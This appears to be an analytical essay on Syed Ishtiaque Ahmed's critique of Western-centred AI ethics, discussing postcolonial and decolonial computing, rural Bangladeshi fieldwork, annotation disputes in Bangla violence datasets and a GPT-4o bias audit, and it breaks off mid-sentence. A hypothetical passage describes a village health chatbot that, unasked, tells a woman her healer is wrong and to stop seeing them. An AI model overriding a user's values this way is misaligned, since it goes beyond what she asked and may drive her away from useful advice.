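# Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed's critique of Western-centred AI ethics

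## Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed and the ideas behind his critique

Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who works on human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Most of his research concerns people with little money or political influence. His January 2021 talk at the university's Centre for Ethics took its title from his central question about "ethical AI": whose intelligence, and whose ethics? In *Whose Intelligence?*, Ahmed (2021) argued that discussion of ethical AI has come to centre on Western societies, and that values more common in the West than elsewhere shape its concerns. He argued that data-driven AI in Bangladesh and India challenges local faith, family values and customs and imposes scientific rationality on them. He proposed a different kind of intelligence that would incorporate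 local values and community participation.

"Western" here refers to ideas and institutions dominant in Europe and North America, without implying that everyone there shares them. The talk's subtitle also mentions ethical pluralism, the view that several moral traditions can be reasonable without being reducible to one set of principles. For example, a pluralist might hold that a family in rural Bangladesh and a hospital in Toronto each have a defensible answer to who should hear a patient's diagnosis first, and that we don't need a single rule to choose between them.

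Ahmed grew up in Bangladesh. He took bachelor's and master's degrees at the Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology, taught there, and then moved to Cornell University in the United States for his doctorate. He is now an associate director of the Knowledge Media Design Institute (KMDI) at the University of Toronto, which credits him with developing the first human-computer interaction (HCI) community in Bangladesh. According to his University of Toronto staff profile, *Ishtiaque Ahmed*, he has spent fifteen years studying and building technology with marginalised communities in eight countries, including Bangladesh, India, Iraq, Ecuador and Canada. In the early years he worked with garment workers, rickshaw drivers, mobile phone repairers and evicted slum dwellers. Third Space, the research group he founded in Toronto, continues that work.

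Ahmed is also the United Nations Development Programme's national AI consultant for Bangladesh, according to IAI TV's profile *Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed*. He helps to run one of the main academic conferences in AI ethics while disputing the field's assumptions. In 2026 he was an area chair at FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and one of five chairs of CRAFT, its track for critique of the field.

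### The basic terms

AI ethics means the principles, research and professional practice meant to make AI systems fair, accountable and safe. In one much-cited case, an algorithm selected US patients for extra medical care. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) recount in *Decolonial AI* that the algorithm relied on each patient's past health spending, and so rejected African-American patients at a higher rate than white patients. Work that finds such a fault, explains it and proposes a remedy is typical of the field.

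Alignment is the task of making an AI system act according to intended goals or values. The same algorithm was misaligned in this sense, because it was meant to find the patients in greatest need but found the most expensive ones. Correcting this would have aligned the system with its purpose, but would have left open who ought to set the purpose. Cultural alignment is the narrower task of fitting a system to the language, concepts and values of the community that uses it. For example, a health chatbot for Bangladeshi villages has to recognise the words villagers use for their illnesses.

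The Global South consists of the countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific that have less wealth and power in the world economy, many of them former colonies. Ahmed's work often uses the example of Bangladesh, which was under British rule until 1947. His usual method there is ethnography, which involves observing and talking with people in their own setting over a long period. An ethnographer who spends time in a settlement can learn things that a survey counting its phones would miss, such as who borrows them, who repairs them and what their owners hide from relatives.

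Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to people as knowers, by disbelieving them or by lacking the concepts to understand what they say. A nurse commits it when she discounts a patient's account of pain because of the patient's accent. It can also occur across whole disciplines. *Insidious by Design* (2026), a study of bias in large language models, draws on the scholar Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni's observation that academic work often treats African scholars as suppliers of raw experience and imports the concepts for interpreting it. The study raises the concern that language models reproduce this division of labour in answers that most users would not recognise as biased.

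### Postcolonial computing

Much of the vocabulary of Ahmed's critique comes from *Postcolonial Computing* (Irani, Vertesi and colleagues, 2010), a paper by five researchers in California and Georgia. It was written when HCI had begun to take an interest in "the developing world" and many well-meant products had failed there. The researchers proposed studying how relations inherited from colonial rule shape the design and use of technology, rather than offering a toolkit for designing for other cultures. They argued that all design, in Silicon Valley as much as in Nairobi, is "culturally located and power laden", and that designers who assume their own methods are neutral will misread the people they design for.

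One of their cases shows how this happens. An American non-governmental organisation, which they call HealthWorks, wanted to sell household water filters to poor Indians and hired an Indian design firm to try out prototypes in homes. The designers drove hundreds of kilometres looking for families who drank dirty river water and often fell ill from it, but found few. Many villagers were content with their water or even proud of it, and their health complaint was too much fluoride in the wells, which the filter could not remove. HealthWorks chose not to pursue this problem. Cheap technology for filtering bacteria already existed in richer markets, whereas a fluoride filter would have needed longer research. Meanwhile, local activists were campaigning for a public, political solution. HealthWorks had started with a product and then looked for users, and it put the interests of those who paid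 ahead of the usual HCI rule of starting from what users need.

Another case concerns knowledge itself and is closer to Ahmed's later argument. In 2009 a project funded by the Australian government tried to let elders of the Yolngu, an Aboriginal people of northern Australia, teach university classes by video from their homelands. A researcher suggested that one elder discuss a traditional story, the Turtle dreaming, on camera with her brother. The elder explained that she was on her grandmother's lands and had no authority to tell the story there. She could tell it at her home settlement, but the mobile connection there was poor. For the Yolngu, the right to tell the story depends on who is speaking and where they are, whereas a database would store it as content that anyone can retrieve from anywhere.

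Irani and colleagues warned against simple contrasts between developed and developing, or traditional and scientific, and denied that there is a single Western way of knowing or designing. They were interested in the mixture that arises when practices meet, such as the Indian farmers, described by the anthropologist Akhil Gupta, who think about soil in terms of both chemistry and humours. A critic who sets "the West" against "the South" as two blocks is therefore no longer doing postcolonial computing, even if the critic calls it that.

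The approach continues in *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), a study of universities, industry and government. The researchers observe that shortages of processors and trained teachers contribute to a view of the country as merely "lagging behind". They would rather ask whether Bangladeshi students are learning AI to serve global markets or to address inequities at home.

### Decolonial computing

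Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer at the Open University in Britain whom readers sometimes confuse with Ahmed, thought that the postcolonial approach did not go far enough. In *A Brief Introduction to Decolonial Computing*, Ali (2016) argues from history for decolonial computing, a programme to change whose knowledge and interests direct computing. European expansion after 1492 produced a world economy with a European core and a non-European periphery. Formal colonial rule has ended, but its ways of ranking people and knowledge survive, a condition that the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano named coloniality. Ali concludes that computing, as a product of this modern world, is colonial "through and through".

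The last step is doubtful. Ali makes it conditional on the history being broadly right, but a reader can accept the history and still ask what a shared origin reveals about a particular spam filter or hospital booking system. Answering that takes evidence about the system, and the essay is mostly theory. Its closest thing to a test case is ubiquitous computing, the design of devices that people wear or that fill their surroundings. Theorists in that field speak of "the body" as though bodies had no race. Ali argues that this is because the people who abstract in this way are mostly white, male and Western, and present their own case as universal.

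Ali separates his programme from postcolonial computing on two main points. He says the earlier writers speak of culture and power rather than race, and say nothing about reparations. He wants every practitioner to ask who is doing the computing and from where, then build systems with and for people at the margins of the world economy, drawing on knowledge found there. In the water filter case, a postcolonial critic would ask how the organisation's funding and assumptions produced the wrong device. Ali would also ask what race had to do with the designers' authority, and what the richer party owes.

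Ali also repeats the complaint that postcolonial theory neglects economics. This may be true of literary studies, but it fits Irani and colleagues badly. They describe at some length how the Brazilian firm Unitron built its own Macintosh-compatible computer, and how Apple, which had no legal protection for the Macintosh in Brazil, used its economic weight to have this project of national self-reliance treated as "piracy". The disagreement over economics looks overstated, although the one over race and reparations is real. Ali himself calls decolonial computing "somewhat under-theorised".

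### From computing to AI

In 2020, Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac of the AI laboratory DeepMind and Marie-Therese Png of Oxford applied decolonial theory to AI. They use the term algorithmic coloniality for cases where automated systems continue old patterns of power, and they describe three forms of it. Algorithmic oppression is the automated subordination of one group to another, as when hate-speech detectors mark Black vernacular as toxic. Algorithmic exploitation takes unfair advantage of people. Their examples include poorly paid data labellers and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election. In algorithmic dispossession, rules and standards concentrate power in a few hands. They point to the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows that these countries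 believed did not represent their interests.

They also put a version of Ahmed's question to alignment researchers. If a safe system is one that follows human values, whose values does it represent, and who has the power to put them there? Part of their answer is what they call reverse tutelage, in which the centre learns from the periphery. They mention a system for scoring the toxicity of online comments. The users it affected revealed its limitations, and later releases improved. They also want developers to examine their own assumptions as part of technical work, and to replace benevolence towards affected communities with solidarity.

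The paper interprets cases that others had documented, and these can often be explained more simply. Cambridge Analytica chose Kenya and Nigeria partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. Firms send labelling work to places with low wages and weak labour laws. Colonial history may well explain why the laws and wages differ, but the authors sketch that link more than they establish it. Some of their own cases also don't fit a division between North and South. The New Zealand government first targeted Māori families with a predictive child-welfare system, and the data firm Palantir tested predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval. The authors concede that careless talk of centre and periphery can be reduced to "West and the rest".

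In 2024, a group of data scientists and academics who had read the paper met to discuss it. Woodgate reports in *Decolonial AI*, a summary of the discussion, that they found some of the language "quite thick" and wondered how anyone under pressure to publish would find time for the tactics. They still thought the tactics were effective up to a point.

### Where Ahmed stands

Ahmed draws on both traditions but does not fit neatly into either. His training and methods are closest to those of Irani and colleagues. An early example is a field study, published in 2015, of people displaced by the Hatirjheel waterfront development in Dhaka. Research on mobile computing had largely treated mobility as a convenience for people who move by choice and find working infrastructure wherever they go. The displaced residents had been forced to move, and they had lost infrastructure, reassembled it, shared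 it and repaired it. The conclusion was that mainstream HCI had treated one experience of mobility as universal, and Ahmed's later objection to AI ethics has the same form.

A year later, *Computing beyond Gender-Imposed Limits* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2016) used ethnographic findings from Bangladesh to trace how gender inequality affects each stage of a technology's life, from research with users through design and deployment to use. The inequality it describes is local too, which counts against seeing Ahmed as a defender of local custom against modern technology.

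His language has changed over time. In the abstract of his 2021 talk, he uses "postcolonial computing" for the practices through which AI imposes scientific rationality, whereas Irani and colleagues had meant a way of analysing such practices. By November 2025, the announcement of another seminar, KMDI's *Ethics in Translation* (2025), offered an account of how AI systems "extend colonial legacies", which is closer to the language of the decolonial writers. He shares an interest in religion with Ali, who wanted to bring it into the analysis of computing. Ahmed puts "local faith" first in his list of what AI challenges. The 2021 abstract does not mention race or reparations.

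Ahmed is more careful about generalising than his titles suggest. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Hope, faith, and stories*, by graduate fellow Vinyas Harish, describes a separate Toronto seminar where Ahmed and Sharifa Sultana, then a doctoral student at Cornell, presented case studies of betting, witchcraft and craft in rural Bangladesh. When a historian in the audience asked whether the findings might apply to Indigenous worldviews in North America, Ahmed agreed that they had wide reach but told scholars not to assume that they transfer directly. Scholars would have to find out where the similarities and differences lie.

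Ahmed's views are recorded unevenly across talks, short abstracts, interviews and papers with many co-authors. He states his general thesis about AI ethics most directly in the talks and abstracts, often in a paragraph or two. He also extends it there to annotation, the human work of attaching labels such as "hateful" or "not hateful" to data, and to ground truth, the labels that developers treat as correct when they train or score a system. *AI Ethics Bottom-Up* (Ahmed, 2025) is about both. The papers are longer and better documented, but they are narrower and are the joint work of all their authors. For example, *How do the Global South Diasporas Mobilize for Transnational Political Change?* (Das, Prio and colleagues, 2026), on which Ahmed is the last of five authors, studies migrants, remittances and boycotts in Bangladeshi politics.

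Fieldwork of this kind can show that a particular community reasons differently from how designers assumed. Showing that AI ethics as a field leaves out such reasoning requires separate evidence about the field's guidelines, its datasets and the people who write them.

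## The argument that AI ethics treats Western values as universal

Ahmed draws on fieldwork in Bangladeshi villages to argue against mainstream AI ethics. He and Sharifa Sultana presented three studies at the Toronto seminar, on villagers who bet on cricket, healers whom Ahmed and Sultana call witches, and craftspeople who make quilts and religious statues.

### Three studies from rural Bangladesh

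In Harish's account for the Schwartz Reisman Institute, people in the West bet on a team by considering home advantage, past results and injuries, so for them betting is largely an exercise in probability. Ahmed found that faith, nationalism, luck and hope played a much bigger part in the bets of villagers who watch cricket at the local tea stall. A man who backs Bangladesh against a stronger side may be showing loyalty as well as making a forecast, and software that scores only the forecast would count his bet as a mistake.

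Other research on gambling suggests this contrast is too simple. D'Agati, in *I Feel Like I'm Going to Win*, a study from the University of Turin, interviewed 67 recreational gamblers about the superstitions they use to try to influence or control results. Blumenstock and Olckers (2020), in *Gamblers Learn from Experience*, analysed the financial transactions of more than 50,000 Kenyan smartphone users. The sports gamblers in this group bet less after poor results and more after good ones, and the two effects were equally large. This fits Bayesian updating, the standard mathematical rule for revising a belief given new evidence. The Kenyan findings may not hold in Bangladesh, and transactions show what people do rather than what they think. A villager could pray before every match and still bet less after a bad month. The tea-stall study is therefore better evidence about what betting means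 to people than about whether they can reason with probabilities.

Sultana and Ahmed (2019), in *Witchcraft and HCI*, had already linked the healers' work to questions of morality and modernity. In the seminar, Ahmed gave the example of a villager with a broken hand, who may see a doctor or nurse for a splint and painkillers and also consult a witch about why the injury happened. The witch takes a spiritual view of the cause, often discusses family tensions, money troubles and other pressures, and tries to prevent the next illness. Ahmed and Sultana see a tension between faith-based practice and Western medical rationality. The two differ on what it takes to be well, but villagers seem to manage the tension by going to the clinic to treat the bone and to the healer to understand why it broke.

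The third study was about nakshi-katha, embroidered quilts in which makers record family events, myths and religious occasions. Ahmed contrasted their concrete symbols with the abstraction of a bar chart, which can represent any dataset. *Seeing in Context* (2021) reports the underlying research, a six-month ethnography with quilt makers, makers of Hindu idols and witchcraft practitioners. Participants tended to represent things with concrete units, tied their designs to local practices and places, and treated the material as part of the meaning. *Seeing in Context* concludes that knowing these conventions could help designers make tools that more people in rural Bangladesh can use.

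This is the best supported of the three findings, because a similar one comes from another country. In *The constitution, scale, and many dimensions of the modern\colonial world-system*, Ahmed Ansari, a design scholar at New York University, told Raval about his work at Karachi's largest public hospital. Many patients from rural Sindh could not understand the hospital's abstract pictograms, but they immediately understood realistic drawings of someone doing something.

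### From the villages to AI ethics

Ahmed doesn't set his argument out in steps, but his 2021 abstract and Harish's account of the seminar support this reconstruction:

1. People in these villages judge chance, illness and the recording of events in ways that differ from what most designers of AI take for granted.
2. They have reasons for judging as they do, and these practices serve purposes they value, so the differences are not simply errors.
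3. AI systems, and the ethics meant to govern them, rest on ideas of intelligence, evidence and harm that are more common in the West, and their makers present those ideas as universal.
4. When such systems reach the villages, they impose scientific rationality and push local faith, family values and customs aside.
5. AI ethics should therefore move away from universal notions of intelligence and develop local, "situated" frameworks, with communities taking part.

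The fieldwork supports the claim of difference well, and the healing and quilt studies make a fair case that the practices serve a purpose. It gives less support to the claim that AI pushes these practices aside, because the three studies, as Harish recounts them, are about betting, healing and craft, and none involves an AI system. *Seeing in Context* more cautiously describes a "risk" that modern ways of presenting information will sideline communities.

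The claim about the field needs evidence from the people who build and study AI. Harish gives the example of a focus-group study of patients' worries about medical AI at a leading American hospital. More than 90% of its participants were white, and many were highly educated or had personal or family ties to health care. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, which Ahmed co-wrote, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who develop, manage or assess machine-learning systems, for about an hour each. They also asked the interviewees to comment on passages from the documentation of three language models, PaLM 2, BLOOM and Llama 2.

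Most of these practitioners said their work seldom gave them occasion to examine assumptions. They went back to one when a result surprised them. One technical lead said he or she took some things for granted while checking data and questioned them only when a model performed better than expected. Teams often tried to turn doubts into scores, which hid the ambiguity without removing it. They noted assumptions informally, in change logs or requirements documents, and later forgot the reasons for them. A data scientist said he read the safety reports that accompany language models the way people read "terms and conditions". A developer's most basic assumption was that numbers can model human behaviour, because otherwise there would be no work to do.

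These habits suggest how a culturally specific idea could persist unnoticed. If everyone on a team shares an idea of what illness is, it will rarely produce results that surprise them, so nobody will re-examine it. This is an inference, because Mothilal and colleagues did not compare regions or sort the assumptions by cultural origin, and 18 of the 22 participants were in the Global North. They show that practitioners leave assumptions unexamined, which is only part of what Ahmed's argument requires.

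Ahmed and his co-authors' remedy is to write down each assumption as a premise that supports a stated goal. They try this on the PaLM 2 technical report, which answers "No" to a required question about whether any group of annotators was given priority. If the goal was inclusive hiring, that answer rests on a view of what inclusion means, a belief that doing nothing is better than raising some group's share, and a belief that hiring stays inclusive when nobody gets priority. The exercise is useful, and a team in Dhaka or Seattle could do it equally well. They are therefore recommending a general method, which is slightly at odds with a call for local frameworks.

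### A health chatbot and the healer

Suppose a health chatbot for the villages sorts every message by symptom, urgency and treatment. A woman writes that she has fallen and broken her hand, a week after a quarrel about money with her husband's family, and asks why this happened to her. The chatbot identifies a suspected fracture, asks about numbness and swelling, and sends her to a clinic. This is good advice, but the chatbot has no category for her question, so it ignores the quarrel over money, which a healer would have treated as part of the problem.

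A careful doctor in Toronto would want to know about the quarrel too, because a broken hand can be a sign of violence at home. The chatbot therefore misses some things because of its narrow design, not because of Western medicine.

The chatbot would override her in a different exchange. She writes that a healer has traced the injury to bad feeling in the family. The developers have trained the chatbot to correct medical misinformation, so it tells her that the healer is wrong and advises her not to go back. She had not asked it to judge the healer's explanation, and she may stop using it and lose its advice about fractures as well. Sultana, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *'Socheton'*, found a real version of this problem in reproductive health. They carried out a ten-month ethnography with 41 participants to inform a "culturally appropriate" AI tool, and report that many communities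 in the Global South regard much of the standard educational content as misinformation or find its language unsuitable.

The developers could fix a good deal of this. They could teach the chatbot the villagers' vocabulary, have it ask about the household, and stop it from contradicting healers when there is no danger. Someone who cared only about mending bones would agree to all of these changes, because a tool that people trust works better. But Ahmed also thinks the villagers' own ideas should help shape what the chatbot is for, including what counts as getting well.

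The weakest step in the argument is from describing how people live to prescribing how AI ethics should work, and neither the example nor the field studies justify it. If the healer advises the woman to leave her hand without a splint, the developers can't decide whether to defer just from the fact that healers have an honoured place in the village. They need a further premise, perhaps that outsiders shouldn't override people's considered values in matters that mainly concern those people. I suspect most readers would accept something like it, but it is itself a universal moral principle. Harish reports that Ahmed rejects "universal" notions of intelligence, which is not the same as rejecting universal morality, so Ahmed needn't be contradicting himself, but he still needs an argument for the ethical conclusion.

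### The universalist reply

Defenders of common principles can point out that countries in the Global South, not only Western ones, have already agreed to some. In November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, voted to approve its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The UN development agency UNDP, which Ahmed advises on AI in Bangladesh, cites that vote when introducing its *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). According to *UN Global Digital Compact*, an analysis by the digital rights organisation Access Now, the UN General Assembly has also agreed by consensus that AI affects human rights and that some uses are incompatible with them.

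A better argument than the vote comes from a scholar who shares many of Ahmed's concerns. The legal scholar Chinmayi Arun (2019), in *AI and the Global South*, treats the South as plural: it includes refugees in Europe and the poor of countries whose elites are rich. Victoria Heath's summary, in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021), sets out Arun's four cases of harm:

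- Facebook, a product designed in the North, played a role in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar.
- In India a software billionaire, Nandan Nilekani, helped to create the biometric identity system Aadhaar, which has shut people out of welfare.
- European governments and aid agencies collect biometric data from refugees.
- China sells surveillance technology to authoritarian governments in countries such as Ethiopia and Zimbabwe.

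In the Indian and Chinese cases, the people responsible are not Western. Someone who loses her rations because of Aadhaar gains little from hearing that ethics should be local, since the officials and businessmen who built the system are also local and are better placed than she is to say what Indian values are. She needs a claim that holds against her own government, and Arun finds one in international human rights law, which "offers a standard and a threshold" for debates about AI. Arun also wants design to start from the history, culture and economy of each society. One of the chapter's proposals would require companies and governments to assess the effects on human rights and consult the public before they take an existing system into a new market.

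Effoduh's *TWAILing AI Governance* (2025) offers an answer to this, also from the South. It draws on Third World Approaches to International Law, a school of legal scholars who hold that international law is not neutral and helps to keep global hierarchies in place. They have a point about the UNESCO vote, because governments cast it and nobody asked the villagers at the tea stall. Governments can also agree on a word such as "dignity" while meaning different things by it. But a law with an unequal history can still help someone whose own state has wronged her, and these critics would need to say what she should appeal to instead.

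The universalist reply seems to me to succeed against the claim that AI ethics can do without common principles, but it is weaker against the claim that such principles leave most design questions open. A right to health doesn't determine what a chatbot should say about a healer. Ahmed could keep nearly everything his fieldwork supports under Arun's position, which is a universal threshold with local design above it. Neither Ahmed's abstract nor Harish's account of the seminar mentions the Recommendation or human rights law, so it isn't clear whether he would accept Arun's position.

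### Whether local ethics shelters harm

Local practices, including healing, can be cruel. Rajbangshi (2025), in *The After Effects of Witch Hunting*, studied witch hunts in communities other than those where Ahmed and Sultana worked. People there use the word "witch" differently, for the victim, and the accuser is a healer, called a Bej or Oja. The village headman or other villagers pay the healer a lump sum to find the witch. Rajbangshi found that local healers instigate most of the hunts and mostly pick women, especially labourers, widows and the old. Some of the healers are women themselves, and sometimes one healer disputes another's accusation.

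This shows a danger in the authority that makes healers valuable to their clients, though it is not direct evidence about the healers in Ahmed's study. Someone with the authority to trace an injury to trouble in the family also has the authority to say who caused it. If the chatbot in the earlier example deferred to every such diagnosis, it could repeat an accusation against the woman's sister-in-law.

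Minorities face a related problem, because a country has more than one local ethics. In *The Good, The Bad and The Ugly*, Rof, Eshita and colleagues (2025) studied young Indigenous social media users in the Chittagong Hill Tracts of Bangladesh, whose values differ from those of the country's mainstream. An AI system fitted to "Bangladeshi values" could be as foreign to them as an American one. Even Ahmed's craft study includes this kind of exclusion, since caste restricts who may train to make Hindu idols.

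Ahmed has a partial reply. In their 2016 paper, he and his colleagues count gender inequality among the things that limit what computing can do. A strict relativist, who holds that each community's customs are right for it, would have no grounds for this criticism of local arrangements. Ahmed instead argues for pluralism, which allows that some customs are unreasonable. He and Sultana have also raised the difficulty in public. They were among the fifteen organisers of a 2023 workshop on ethical pluralism at CSCW, a conference on how people work together through computers, and the call for papers included a question about pluralism's possible negative consequences.

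Ahmed treats gender inequality as a problem and defends faith-based healing. Both judgements may well be right, but he has not given a rule for telling the two kinds of case apart. Arun's threshold would supply one, and so might a requirement that the people with least power in a community have a real say in what counts as its values. That requirement would fit Ahmed's call for community participation, but he would have to say whose participation he means.

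### Whether "Western" and "local" come apart

Ansari, who ran the hospital study in Karachi, thinks cultural differences go so deep that people can inhabit different worlds, and he does not defend Western universalism. But he questions what scholars can do with those differences. He told Raval that cultures constantly borrow from one another and that colonial rule broke the continuity of those it reached, leaving people with a "tenuous" relation to their own past. On this view, nobody can simply go to a village and collect an untouched local ethics to build into a machine.

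Ansari asks what one account of Bantu philosophy, in which a being is a kind of force that can grow stronger or weaker, would imply about whether an AI system is a person. He then points out that he is an outsider working from second-hand reports, and calls such speculation dangerous. The question of who is translating a culture's ideas, and for whom, applies both to Ansari, a Pakistani scholar in New York, and to Ahmed in Toronto. It doesn't make either of them wrong, but a villager might describe her visit to the healer differently from the way a conference paper does.

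The three studies already contain some of this mixing. The villager with the broken hand uses both the clinic and the healer, and cricket, on which the men at the tea stall place their hopes, came to Bengal with the British. The 2010 paper on postcolonial computing by Irani and colleagues offers a way to think about this through "generative" models of culture, in which people keep making their culture rather than carrying it as a fixed set of traits. Ahmed works in that tradition, but the contrast between Western probability and Bengali faith in Harish's account is closer to treating culture as fixed.

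Ansari raises another problem that Ahmed's call for situated frameworks leaves open. A world in which many cultures develop on their own terms would contain people with incompatible desires and values. Two villages with different customs may be able to leave each other alone, but not if they share a hospital booking system or a social media platform, because somebody has to choose its rules.

Ahmed's reply to the charge of overgeneralising is his warning at the seminar against applying findings from one community directly to another. The warning is sound, but it also limits his own conclusions. If findings from Bangladeshi villages may not hold for Indigenous peoples in North America, they may not hold for Kenya or Peru either, and three studies from one country cannot show what the Global South as a whole needs from AI ethics. They can refute the claim that everyone thinks about illness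 or evidence in the same way, since one well-documented village that thinks differently is enough to disprove it. To say what should replace that claim, researchers would have to study each community in turn and then find a way to settle the cases in which the communities disagree.

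## Who decides what counts as correct data

AI developers can't wait for communities to agree, because systems that sort text usually learn from labelled examples, most of which have only one label. In his November 2025 talk on ground truth, Ahmed argued that AI ethics must therefore go beyond principles. Millions of annotators, many on insecure contracts in the Global South, turn ambiguous material into labels. He said their decisions and working conditions determine what counts as accurate or ethical data.

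A company can adopt a rule against religious hatred, and Arun's human rights threshold would support it, but someone still has to decide whether a particular comment is hateful. That part of Ahmed's argument is hard to dispute. The larger claim, that labelling reproduces global hierarchies of labour, language and legitimacy, needs evidence from actual datasets.

### From a post to a score

Readers could interpret this invented Bangla comment, posted under a news video about an attack on a Hindu temple, in different ways: "They insulted our faith, so they should not weep now. Allah will judge them." One reader might see a kind of restraint, because the commenter leaves punishment to God. Another might see an excuse for the attack, and a third might see a threat.

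In *Data, Annotation, and Meaning-Making* (2024), Rifat, Safir and colleagues, with Ahmed as last author, examined how a Bangladeshi student project labelled real comments of this kind. They studied 30 disputed comments, held a three-hour focus group with the six annotators and interviewed three of the project's researchers, two of whom became co-authors. They do not name the dataset, but its size matches that of Vio-Lens (Saha, Junaed and colleagues, 2023), and the two papers share authors.

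The students made their first choices before any comments were labelled. They picked 200 YouTube videos about violent incidents in Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal and collected more than 168,000 comments. They discarded comments that mixed languages, used software to select about 20,000 on relevant topics, and had the first 6,046 labelled. If the invented comment had been half in English, it would have been discarded, and no model trained on this dataset would have learned from it.

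The two student leaders then needed categories. They adapted four from a 1990 paper on cultural violence by the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung, and took a fifth, "social rights", from their own analysis of the comments. Annotators gave each comment a number:

| Score | Category | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Peace or non-violence | Non-violence |
| 1 | Social rights | Non-violence |
| 2 | Justification of violence | Passive violence |
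| 3 | Deportation, or forcing people to change their way of life | Direct violence |
| 4 | Killing or attack | Direct violence |

None of the categories concerned faith, although the students had used religious keywords to find the material. The leaders told Rifat and colleagues that they didn't know how they would validate such a category. Annotators have to label the invented comment as peace, justification or attack, so one who thinks it is mainly a prayer has no way to record that.

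The guideline was a decision tree, a series of questions leading to a score. It offered no clear help with religious language, and the annotators disagreed about a real comment that read "May Allah destroy them". To reduce bias, they also saw each comment without its video. An annotator would therefore miss the most important fact about the invented comment, since "they should not weep now" is much worse under a report of a burnt temple than under a cricket result.

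The six annotators, three Hindus and three Muslims, all came from one university's computer science department. Four were men and two were women. One looked up unfamiliar Islamic terms on Google, and the project consulted no Hindu or Muslim scholar. The annotators tried to be objective, but their own lives affected the scores. A Muslim woman gave a 3 to a comment telling female journalists to wear the hijab, because she considered what she wore her own business. Muslim annotators rated some anti-Hindu comments as more violent than their Hindu colleagues did, perhaps to compensate for their own position.

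At least one annotator disagreed with the others on more than 1,200 comments, about a fifth of the total. Sometimes one gave a 1 and another a 4. The leaders generally settled these cases by majority. Suppose four annotators give the invented comment a 2, one gives it a 0 and one a 4. The final label is 2, and the model's training data leaves out the other two readings.

Developers then score the model against the annotators' labels, often with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels for a category that match the annotators' labels, and recall is the share of the annotators' labels for that category that the model reproduces. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. If annotators mark 100 comments as passive violence and the model flags 50, of which 40 match, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4 and F1 is about 0.53.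 Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

The best model that Saha and colleagues tested on Vio-Lens reached a macro F1 of about 71%, which measures agreement with the final labels. A model that labelled the invented comment peaceful would score lower, even though one of the six annotators had labelled it the same way.

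### How much of this is Western

Rifat and colleagues conclude that Western, secular research habits excluded faith from the dataset. They have some evidence for this. The students borrowed their categories from a European paper that contains little about South Asia, hesitated to depart from what reviewers in their field accept, and checked religious terms on English-language websites.

But the project was also an undergraduate thesis by two students with little money and a small circle of classmates to recruit from. A similar project in Norway might have left out theologians too. Rifat and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of resources, but a study of one project cannot separate the effect of that shortage from the effect of Western norms. Nobody relabelled the comments with a faith category to see whether agreement improved.

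Such a category would not have settled the hardest cases. An annotator who knows that the invented comment is religious still has to decide whether it excuses violence. Consulting religious experts also raises a problem, because a conservative scholar might have given the hijab comment a 0. The woman who gave it a 3 was a Bangladeshi Muslim speaking from experience, so it would be odd to call her judgment foreign.

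*The Consensus Trap*, a broader review by Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), also with Ahmed as last author, supports the general point about disagreement. They started from 30,897 papers at seven computing conferences and analysed 346 of them. They argue that majority voting treats real differences of view as errors, and that the winning view is typically Western, white and male. In one experiment they cite, changing who sat on a simulated jury of annotators changed 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic. The choice of annotators therefore matters mostly for contested comments, which are the ones people care about.

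Munir and colleagues want datasets to preserve the spread of answers and the reasons for them. This would be an improvement, and a dataset could easily record that the invented comment split the annotators four to one to one. That record would give a platform better information, but the platform would still have to delete the comment or leave it up, so it would need a rule for split cases, such as sending them to a human moderator. Munir and colleagues faced the same problem when they chose papers for their review, because each paper had to be either included or left out. They sensibly moved a paper forward if two of three reviewers wanted it, and discussed disputes until they reached consensus.

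### Tests of language models

If labels and language coverage matter, they should affect how models perform. The most direct evidence on Bangla comes from *LLM-Based Multi-Task Bangla Hate Speech Detection*, a paper Ahmed co-wrote with Hasan, Alam and colleagues for the ACL language-technology conference in 2026. Their dataset, BanglaMultiHate, has separate labels for the type of hate, its severity and its target. The same researchers used labels of this kind in a 2025 competition. According to *Retriv at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025), a paper by one of the competing teams, the competition had 48,234 texts and six type labels, including "religious hate". An annotator could mark the invented comment as religious in type and mild in severity, instead of combining both judgments in one number.

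Hasan and colleagues compared large general-purpose models with BanglaBERT, a smaller model pretrained on a large body of Bangla text. The large models rivalled it after fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that saves computation by training only a small set of added weights. Hasan and colleagues conclude that "culturally grounded pretraining" is still crucial. The comparison shows that exposure to Bangla helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from culture and how much from vocabulary and grammar. The paper first came out in October 2025, so the large models in it are probably more than a year old.

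Scores in this field have not obviously changed much since Vio-Lens. Hasan (2025), in *Catalyst at BLP-2025 Task 1*, reports a micro F1 of 73.05% for the system that came seventh at identifying the type of hate. This can't be compared directly with the Vio-Lens figure, because the dataset is different and micro F1 pools all the texts, so common categories dominate the score.

Ahmed has also helped to test what a chatbot writes in Bangla. For *Auditing Political Bias in Text Generation by GPT-4* (2025), Das, Ahmed and Guha gave 2,235 posts about Bengali politics to GPT-4o, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, in March 2025. They asked it to reply as a Bengali, then as a left-wing, right-wing, Muslim, Hindu, Bangladeshi or Indian Bengali. Software placed each reply in a 512-dimensional space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. On average, the replies written as a Bengali with no other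 label were closer to the left-wing replies than to the right-wing ones.

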